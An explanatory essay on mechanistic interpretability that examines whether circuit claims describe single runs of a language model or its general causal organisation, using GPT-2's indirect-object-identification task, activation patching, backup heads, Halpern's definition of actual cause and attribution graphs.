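# What circuit claims in interpretability refer to: single runs of a model or its causal organisation

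## What is a circuit, and what can it mean to say that a model has one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal parts. Much of the work consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a part of a network, usually small, that researchers credit with producing a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers then report that the model "has" or "implements" the circuit, which suggests that the circuit is a component of the model, as an amplifier is a component of a radio. However, the evidence usually comes from runs of the model on chosen inputs, and researchers need a further argument to conclude from those runs how the model is built.

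### Weights, activations and the computational graph

A language model takes in text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

The computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 124 million of them. The model computes activations from its weights and the input text, so they differ from input to input. Similarly, the formulas in a spreadsheet stay the same while the values in the cells change when someone enters new data.

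GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each text token in the input, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If h₀ stands for the stream at the start, A₁ for what the attention heads of layer 1 add and M₁ for what the layer's MLP block adds, then

h₁ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁

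and after the twelve layers of GPT-2 small

h₁₂ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A₁₂ + M₁₂).

(This leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The model computes its logits from the last value of the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head multiplies the stream by weight matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value" at every position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and gives each of those positions a share of attention based on how well its key matches. The head adds a mixture of their values in those proportions. People often call these shares "attention weights", which is misleading because they are activations. The matrices are the same for every prompt, but which earlier word supplies the information depends on the prompt. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms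 the information at each position separately.

Because the stream is a running sum, each component receives the sum of everything earlier components have added. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, therefore represent the model as a computational graph. Its nodes are the model's components, from the input to the logits, and an edge runs from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. With the MLP blocks, the input and the output, that makes 158 nodes, and counting the connections between them gives 11,611 edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a finer division, with four nodes per head, for its key, query, value and output.

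The architecture fixes the edges in such a graph, so they are the same for every input, but the values passed along them vary with the input. Someone who marks out part of the graph may therefore mean either the connections or the values passed along them in a particular run.

### A running example, and two ways to experiment on it

A single example can illustrate most of the questions about circuits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, and generated prompts for it from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting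 the other.

GPT-2 small is good at indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 prompts, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The mean gap between the two logits, called the "logit difference", was 3.56. A gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. A circuit for IOI is a subgraph of the model's computational graph that contains the parts responsible for this behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one with 26 attention heads.

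Researchers find and test such subgraphs by interfering with the model while it runs. In activation patching they run the model on a first prompt, replace one internal activation with the value it has on a second prompt, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The second prompt might be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sam gave the bottle to", which keeps the grammar and removes the clue. The effect of the patched component is

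effect = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M is some measure of the output, here the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A large positive effect means that the original activation favoured "Mary".

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average over many prompts, or to its value on another input (in which case ablation and patching are the same operation). Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average output as a kind of constant, and instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names. Hanna and colleagues add that activations are seldom zero in normal use, so a drop in performance may come from the network's unusual state and reveal little about the component's role. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit tests whether the circuit can do the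 task alone. Researchers call the circuit faithful to the extent that the model's behaviour survives.

### Types and tokens

"GPT-2 has an IOI circuit" is ambiguous in a way that philosophers describe with the distinction between types and tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* introduces the distinction with Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose". One person may count three words in the line ("rose", "is" and "a") and another may count ten, and both are right. C. S. Peirce called the three words types and the ten words tokens. A type is a general sort of thing that can recur, and its tokens are its particular instances.

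The same distinction applies to causal statements. "The ice on the step made the postman fall on Tuesday" is about one event, while "Ice on steps makes people fall" is about a pattern that also applies to steps nobody has walked on yet. For neural networks, a token-level claim is about one run of a model on one input, and a type-level claim is about a pattern that can recur in many runs. "Token" here means a single instance, not a unit of text, so an explanation of one run on a prompt of fifteen text tokens is token-level however many of those text tokens it mentions.

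### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence "GPT-2 has an IOI circuit" can then mean at least the following.

1. The single-run reading: when the model processed the prompt about Mary and John, these activations produced "Mary".
2. The average reading: over this set of prompts, these components have a large effect on the logit difference on average.
3. The organisational reading: the model is so organised that these parts would play these roles across a stated range of inputs and interventions.

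On the single-run reading, a circuit claim is a token-level claim, about a particular run of the model. Repeating the run changes little, because the same weights and prompt give the same activations, apart from small numerical differences.

An average over prompts is harder to classify as token-level or type-level. It summarises many token-level facts but may not be true of any single run. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2 points on half the prompts and has no effect on the other half, the average drop is 1 point, even though no prompt has a drop of that size. The average becomes a type-level claim only when someone treats the prompts as a sample from a wider population, and the claim then depends on which population they choose.

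The organisational reading is type-level from the start. It concerns the model's causal organisation, the pattern of dependence among its parts, including what would happen on prompts and under interventions that nobody has tried. The meaning of the claim therefore depends heavily on its "stated range". It might cover the 15 templates, all English sentences in which one of two named people gives the other something, or sentences with three names, and the claim's chance of being true differs in each case. The range should also include interventions, because what a part does on an undisturbed run may differ from what it would do on a disturbed one. Wang and colleagues, for example, found heads that take on a role in IOI only after the experimenter has disabled the heads that normally perform it.

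An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose that the logit difference on the Mary-and-John prompt is 3.5. A researcher patches one attention head with its output from the prompt about Alice, Tom and Sam, and the difference falls to 0.4. The single-run claim is true, because on this prompt the head accounted for 3.1 points, most of the model's preference for "Mary". This result alone does not establish the more general claim that the head supplies the name that is not repeated.

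Suppose the head only ever copies the first name in the sentence. On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bottle to", it copies "John", which works against the right answer, "Mary", and other parts of the model have to compensate. The organisational claim that the head copies the unrepeated name is then false, and the claim that it copies the first name is true. The original experiment could not distinguish these claims because in its prompt the first name was also the unrepeated one.

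The head's mean effect depends on the prompts. If "Mary" comes first in all of them, the mean is about 3.1 points and the head looks central to the task. If half the prompts have the reverse order and the effects are equally large, +3.1 and −3.1 cancel, and a method that ranks components by mean effect would discard the head even though it matters on every prompt.

### What published definitions leave open

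The definition of "circuit" mostly does not settle whether a paper's claim is about a single run of a model or its causal organisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph "for a fixed model computation". That computation could be the model's single pass through one prompt or the function that its fixed weights define for every prompt. The rest of the definition leaves this open, since the subgraph represents parts that jointly contribute to "a particular computation or model behaviour".

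The survey separates two procedures. One traces a prompt-level circuit for a single query. The other combines scores over a dataset of examples to produce a task circuit. But both kinds of circuit fall under the same definition, and Barez and colleagues describe the task circuit as characterising the task as a whole, which an average over the dataset does not establish.

Hanna and colleagues define a model's circuit for a task as "the minimal computational subgraph" that is faithful to the model's behaviour on that task. "The" implies that there is exactly one, and "a model's circuit" suggests a fact about how the model is organised. In the same paper, though, a task consists of clean and corrupted inputs, expected outputs and a metric, so the experiment checks behaviour on a list of prompts. Minimality doesn't guarantee uniqueness either, since two different subgraphs could both be faithful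 and have no unnecessary parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the existence of one stable circuit for each pair of model and task as an assumption that the field makes and that recent work increasingly challenges.

The ambiguity arises partly because the meaning of "circuit" has changed. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), circuits at first consisted of features, the human-interpretable properties that a network encodes, joined by weighted connections. Weights do not change from prompt to prompt, so this older usage is closer to the organisational reading. Later studies extended the term to connections between the activation outputs of heads and other components. Wang and colleagues' nodes, for instance, are "terms in [the model's] forward pass", and so belong to a run of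 the model, but the circuit as a whole is responsible for a behaviour that recurs across runs.

Some recent papers are more explicit about which object a result concerns. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) first extracts a circuit for each input, made up of the highest-scoring components, and then defines the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a chosen proportion of those circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit relative to a set of inputs S and requires its output to match the network's output on S. This is an improvement, but matching outputs is a weak requirement. The paper points out that a circuit with any chosen number of components exists trivially, so the definition alone cannot show that the parts would keep their roles under intervention.

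The name "mechanistic interpretability" arguably implies that circuit claims are about a model's causal organisation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to the idea of a causal mechanism in philosophy and psychology, a function that turns causes into effects and is governed by "lawlike regularities". A pattern confined to one run would hardly count as such a regularity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, similarly argue that a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, and that it is valuable chiefly because it shows how one might change or control the phenomenon.

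### Predicting and editing a model

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for wanting to know a model's mechanisms: predicting what it will do on unfamiliar inputs, and finding and fixing its errors. Both require something close to the organisational reading. A researcher who thought the invented head detected unrepeated names would mispredict its output when the names swapped places. Such a mistake matters more when editing the model, because a change to the weights applies to every later input, not just the prompts the researcher studied. Deleting that head would hurt the model on sentences with "Mary" first and help it on sentences with "John" first.

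According to Barez and colleagues, mechanistic analysis is most needed for purposes such as safety guarantees that must hold beyond the evaluated inputs. They also warn that an intervention on an identified mechanism may work in one setting and fail in another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built variants of four tasks, including IOI, that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. A circuit found on one variant often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on another.

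## What does changing an activation on one prompt show?

Most of the evidence for circuits comes from experiments in which a researcher changes one activation on one prompt and measures the output. Larger studies repeat this experiment over many prompts and components, or approximate it to save computing time.

### Three runs of the model

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure step by step. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, with invented numbers, it goes like this:

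1. The clean run. The researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and saves all the activations. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5.
2. The corrupted run. The researcher changes the prompt so that it ends "Mary gave the bottle to", which makes "John" the right answer, and saves the activations again. "Mary" minus "John" is now −3.5.
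3. The patched run. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt once more, overwrites the output of one attention head with its saved value from the corrupted run, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The logit difference comes out at 1.5.

The effect of the patch is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. This number has no sampling error because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, randomness comes only from sampling inputs or interventions.

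The researcher can also patch in the other direction, by putting the head's clean value into the corrupted run. If Y stands for the logit difference, the two effects are

removal effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the head's corrupted value)

restoration effect = Y(corrupted, with the head's clean value) − Y(corrupted).

The removal effect tests whether the head's original value was necessary for the behaviour, and the restoration effect tests whether that value was sufficient to restore it. Interpretability researchers call the two procedures "noising" and "denoising". If restoring the head's clean value raises the logit difference only from −3.5 to −3.0, the restoration effect is 0.5, a quarter of the removal effect.

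Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple arrangements to show why corrupting a head and restoring it can give different results. If a later component gives the right answer only when heads A and B are both right, corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring one head in the corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because the other is still wrong. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing.

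Sufficiency also depends on where a component sits in the network. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron activates on the combination. Restoring only the neuron to its clean value brings back "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's effect, so a researcher who saw only this result would miss the head.

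### The corrupted prompt decides the question

Patching can only detect parts of the model whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that represents that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

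They also list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. Adapted to the sentence about Mary and John, these include:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What a patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name and its position | Parts that carry the name or its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name, which still comes first | Parts that carry the name but not its position |
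| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Parts that respond to the repetition |
| Alice and Tom … Sam | All the names, and the repetition | Nearly all the parts relevant to the task |

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which explanations a patch can distinguish. A patch from the Alice-and-Tom prompt could not distinguish the invented head, which copies the first name in the sentence, from a head that copies the unrepeated name. With the corrupted prompt in the first row, the first name is "Mary" in both runs, so patching the invented head would have no effect. Patching a head that copies the unrepeated name would have a large effect, because the head would switch from copying "Mary" to copying "John".

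The output measure can also be misleading. In the corrupted run, the model gives "John" a much higher logit than "Mary". A patch that only disrupts the computation may narrow this gap, which raises the "Mary" minus "John" difference and looks like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each name's logit separately.

### What caused this output?

A patch is an experiment on a particular event, the model's output on one prompt. Philosophers call causation between particular events token causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes that it is also called singular or actual causation.

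According to *From Type to Token* (2026), regularities across populations support a type claim, while a token claim depends on what would have happened in one particular event under other conditions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts questions of this second kind about a model's behaviour on the top rung of Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Nobody can rerun the postman's Tuesday without the ice on the step, but a neural network can be rerun with one activation changed, which makes it an unusually good subject for token claims.

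The usual test of a token claim is the "but-for" test from law, which a cause passes if the effect would not have occurred without it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of a patch's effect on the same idea, which it takes from the philosopher David Lewis.

The but-for test has a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without her throw.

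Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that handles this case, revised from one he developed with Pearl. It describes a situation with a causal model M, which consists of variables and an equation for each, and a context u, which fixes everything that comes from outside the model. For a neural network, the variables are activations, the equations are the layers' computations and the context is the prompt. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be an outcome, such as "the model prefers 'Mary'". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

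- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: there are other variables W, with actual values w, and alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

(The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context, and the square brackets contain the interventions.)

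If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC2 extends that test by letting us freeze other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever other variables we freeze at their actual values.

Halpern says that the best one can do is show that this definition is useful, and does not claim to have proved it right. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that actual causation still has no universal mathematical definition, although all the existing frameworks define type causation precisely. A researcher who says that an activation "caused" an output should therefore say which test it passed.

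### Two heads that are each enough

Suppose that two heads, A and B, are both active on the prompt about Mary and John, and that either is enough to make the model answer "Mary":

answer = A or B, with A = 1 and B = 1.

Corrupting either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the answer. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Under Halpern's definition, A = 1 on its own is not an actual cause, because the only useful variable to freeze is B, and B's actual value of 1 keeps the answer right whatever A is. The pair "A = 1 and B = 1" is an actual cause, since setting both to 0 changes the answer and setting only one to 0 does not. Halpern calls each head "part of a cause", which he says is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary language. The original Halpern-Pearl definition allowed variables to be frozen at values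 they did not actually have. With B frozen at 0, changing A changes the answer, so that definition counts A = 1 as a cause by itself. Under both definitions, a removal patch on a single head misses something that contributed to the answer.

Cases like this are called overdetermination. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that intervening on one component at a time will systematically miss such causes, and recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, and patching any one of them then produces a detectable change.

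Mueller also warns that when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first may not be a cause of the third. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. It does not follow that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, in a network, head A may strongly affect head B, and head B may strongly affect the output, while A has almost no effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels B's contribution. Successful patches on each of the two links therefore do not show that A affects the output.

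The opposite mistake is to discard A because patching it leaves the output unchanged. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Previous researchers had traced how the model continues numbered lists. Their circuit included a component in layer 3 that promoted the next item but had no inputs from earlier components. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for components that affect that component's activation rather than the model's output. This search found earlier components, including detectors of particular numbers. These fed detectors of number sequences, which fed detectors of increasing sequences.

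### Backup heads

Suzy and Billy's case is an example of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Language models also contain examples. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI includes "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads, which do more of this copying when the name movers fail.

Suppose a main head contributes 3.0 points to the logit difference, a backup head contributes 0.2, and nothing else contributes, so the logit difference is 3.2. When the researcher removes the main head, the backup's contribution rises to 2.4, and the logit difference falls by only 0.8. Removing only the backup lowers it by 0.2. These two effects add up to 1.0, but removing both heads lowers the logit difference by the full 3.2.

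Now suppose the researcher removes the main head and also freezes the backup at 0.2, its value on the undisturbed run. The logit difference falls to 0.2, a drop of 3.0, which is the main head's actual contribution. This is the freezing step in AC2. Suppose also that the outcome is "the logit difference is at least 1" and that removal is the only alternative to a head's actual value. The main head fails the but-for test, because removing it alone leaves the logit difference at 2.4, but it counts as an actual cause once the backup is frozen. The backup head does not count as a cause. This result depends on the threshold. If the outcome is "at least 3.1", removing the backup alone prevents it, so the backup becomes a cause too.

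*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the real case in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers and also froze the backups at the outputs they had before the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had been sustaining the behaviour.

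Backups are hard to find because they may show no sign of their role while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement of individual components in the undisturbed model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate with the main heads present and again without them, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. In the invented example, the backup's effect grows from 0.2 to 2.4.

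To test the ranking, they measured how often it placed a known backup head above another candidate head. It did so 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the undisturbed model. When they tried other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which suggests that the method detects backups for these particular name movers rather than a general reaction to damage.

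However, the researcher has to know the main heads in advance, and the evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 further tests on four groups of heads, the correlation between the method's ranking and the repair each head actually did averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than a stronger comparison set in only five.

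### When components depend on each other

A backup is one case of a wider problem, which is that a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define this dependence, the interaction, by a formula that reduces to

interaction = removal effect − restoration effect.

In the example with the backup, the removal effect of the main head is 0.8. Suppose the logit difference in the corrupted run is 0, and restoring the main head's clean value there raises it to 3.0. The interaction is then 0.8 − 3.0 = −2.2. It is negative because, on the clean prompt, the rest of the model can make up for much of the effect of removing the main head.

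Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head of GPT-2 small in both directions on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero), one of the main name movers, had an average effect of 2.575 for restoration but only 0.294 for removal. It ranked first among the 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by removal.

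Restoration can also miss heads that contribute to the task. The nine heads that help detect the repeated name had restoration effects close to zero because the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, yet all nine ranked in the top 26 by removal. The correlation between the removal and restoration rankings also depended on the corrupted prompts. It was 0.51 when those prompts used three unrelated names and 0.92 when they only swapped the two names. Researchers who report a head's importance should therefore specify whether they measured it by removal or restoration, and which corrupted prompt they used.

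Even the heads labelled "backup" behave differently from one another. Three of the four backup heads just mentioned had almost the same effect when removed, whether or not the name movers were there. Another backup head, head 2 in layer 11, worked against the right answer in the undisturbed model but in favour of it once the name movers were gone.

### Searching for every cause

Patching more heads together and freezing others would in principle find all the actual causes of an output. This is difficult because each component can be changed, frozen or left to respond, so n components give about 3ⁿ combinations to test.

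*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a method that finds every minimal cause under Halpern's definition. The method calculates the range of outputs that a group of combinations could produce, and discards the group if none of them could change the prediction. The causes it finds are yes-or-no facts about the input rather than heads or neurons, and the researcher has to supply a causal model of how those facts affect one another. In one example, where a network rates a loan applicant as high-risk, the method finds two separate causes: the applicant's high expenses, and their negative cash flow, provided that one other fact about the loan stays as it was.

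With a limit of 180 seconds per run, the method finished every run that had 28 or fewer such facts. At 28 facts there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations. A third of the runs timed out at 30 facts, and all of them did at 34. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations even if each head had only one alternative value. Real activations vary continuously, and Strobel and colleagues treat continuous values as a separate problem. Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to test in a language model, and they may miss a cause that lies in an untested one.

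The results also suggest being careful with the phrase "the cause" of an output, because 68.7% of the 115 runs that finished in the main experiment had more than one minimal cause and 18.3% had none.

### From one run to the model

A single removal patch can show, for example, that replacing one head's output on a prompt with its value on a corrupted prompt, then recomputing the downstream activations, lowered the logit difference by 2.0. If the effect is zero, the patch shows that this replacement did not change the logit difference. It does not show that the head was doing nothing, because a second head may have been enough by itself, a backup may have taken over, or the corrupted prompt may have left the head's activation unchanged.

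Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the result proves that they can produce this dependence. But the effect may require "Mary" to come first, or a backup head to be inactive, and we can't tell from one run which of its conditions mattered.

A single patch is better evidence against a general claim than for one. If someone claims that a head always copies the unrepeated name, one prompt on which it copies the other name refutes the claim.

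The result of an ablation can depend on the choice of prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The other heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. When the researchers checked each pair of prompts separately, this pattern held on 860 of the 1,000, so an experiment on one of the other 140 pairs would not have shown it.

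## What does a circuit traced on one prompt describe?

A single patch measures how much one component affects the output. It does not show the steps in between, and finding them all by patching would take a very large number of experiments. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to map many of these steps at once for a single prompt. They call the map an attribution graph. They tested the method on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

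### A stand-in for the MLP blocks

Single neurons in an MLP block often respond to many unrelated things, so they work poorly as the units of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks using units that are easier to interpret, which they call features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each text token.

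A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the activations of that layer's features and ŷ_ℓ the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output y_ℓ, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Training adjusts the encoder matrices E and decoder matrices D to reduce the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.

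Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a "replacement model". Its errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top choice for the next text token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test included only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.)

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" that removes these errors:

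1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. At every layer and position they add an error node, equal to y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, which supplies whatever the transcoder missed.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, so that each head gives every position the same share of attention as in the original run.
4. They also freeze the numbers by which layer normalisation divides the stream.

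The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on this prompt because, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder has captured the model's computation. Even a transcoder that always produced zeros would give an exact match, because the error nodes would equal the full MLP outputs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the two models behave identically only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

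### Edges and pruning

Once attention and normalisation are frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and w_st is the total weight of all the direct paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature (an activation of 2.0 times a weight of 1.5), 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.7 from an error node. These edges add up to its whole input, 4.2. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace the 0.7 back further.

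Error nodes sometimes hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

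B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence of each node on every other over paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten. Often hundreds of nodes remain, and the researchers sort those with similar roles into groups, or "supernodes", by hand.

The size of the circuit depends partly on the chosen threshold. For one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold of 0.8 left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 0.95 left 236.

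### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

The graph contains the two-step route. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote a group of features labelled "say Austin". "Capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps on this prompt and also uses a shortcut.

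They tested this by intervening in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it produce words that were not capitals. They then took "California" features from the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the most convincing test because the two-step account predicts that particular answer, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

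Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The researchers apply each change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at values computed beforehand, so the direct effect of one feature on another within the range follows from the same arithmetic that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, inhibiting A will almost certainly lower B. The real test is whether C and the output change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

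Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect on the output, so the researchers set features to negative multiples of their original values. Because this is a stronger change than removing the feature, it can show that the output is sensitive to the feature, but not that the feature passes the but-for test.

### How closely do the graphs match the model?

Ameisen and colleagues used several measures of how well the graph matches the model. For one, they ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

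They also compared the effects of the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the size of the response diverged more than its direction. A graph therefore describes a feature's effects more reliably a few layers on than at the end of the network.

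Two further scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. In an example about telephones, features supplied 80% of the input to nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output, but only 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran entirely through features. Transcoders trained separately for each layer scored 78% and 37% on the same prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes.

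Some papers from 2026 report closer agreement between replacement models and the originals, mostly in their outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested transcoder replacements for four language models on 50 prompts per model at each stage of its task. The replacement for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the 50% above, which came from a test that excluded easy predictions. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator without any error correction and ran it on 512 prompts. In the example images, the replacement kept the overall composition, and the differences were mostly in fine details.

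Two systems can produce the same outputs through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model's, and that the difference would then appear on unfamiliar inputs.

### The wrong model or the wrong scope

A claim based on an attribution graph can fail because the replacement model works differently from the original, or because the graph covers only one prompt. Better transcoders would help with the first problem but not the second.

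Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how the replacement model could mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this path into features in layer 1, because one of its features can write to many layers. It also hides a stage at which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains the longer chain, the graph misdescribes the run it was made from. Even a token-level claim based on a graph therefore needs testing in the original model.

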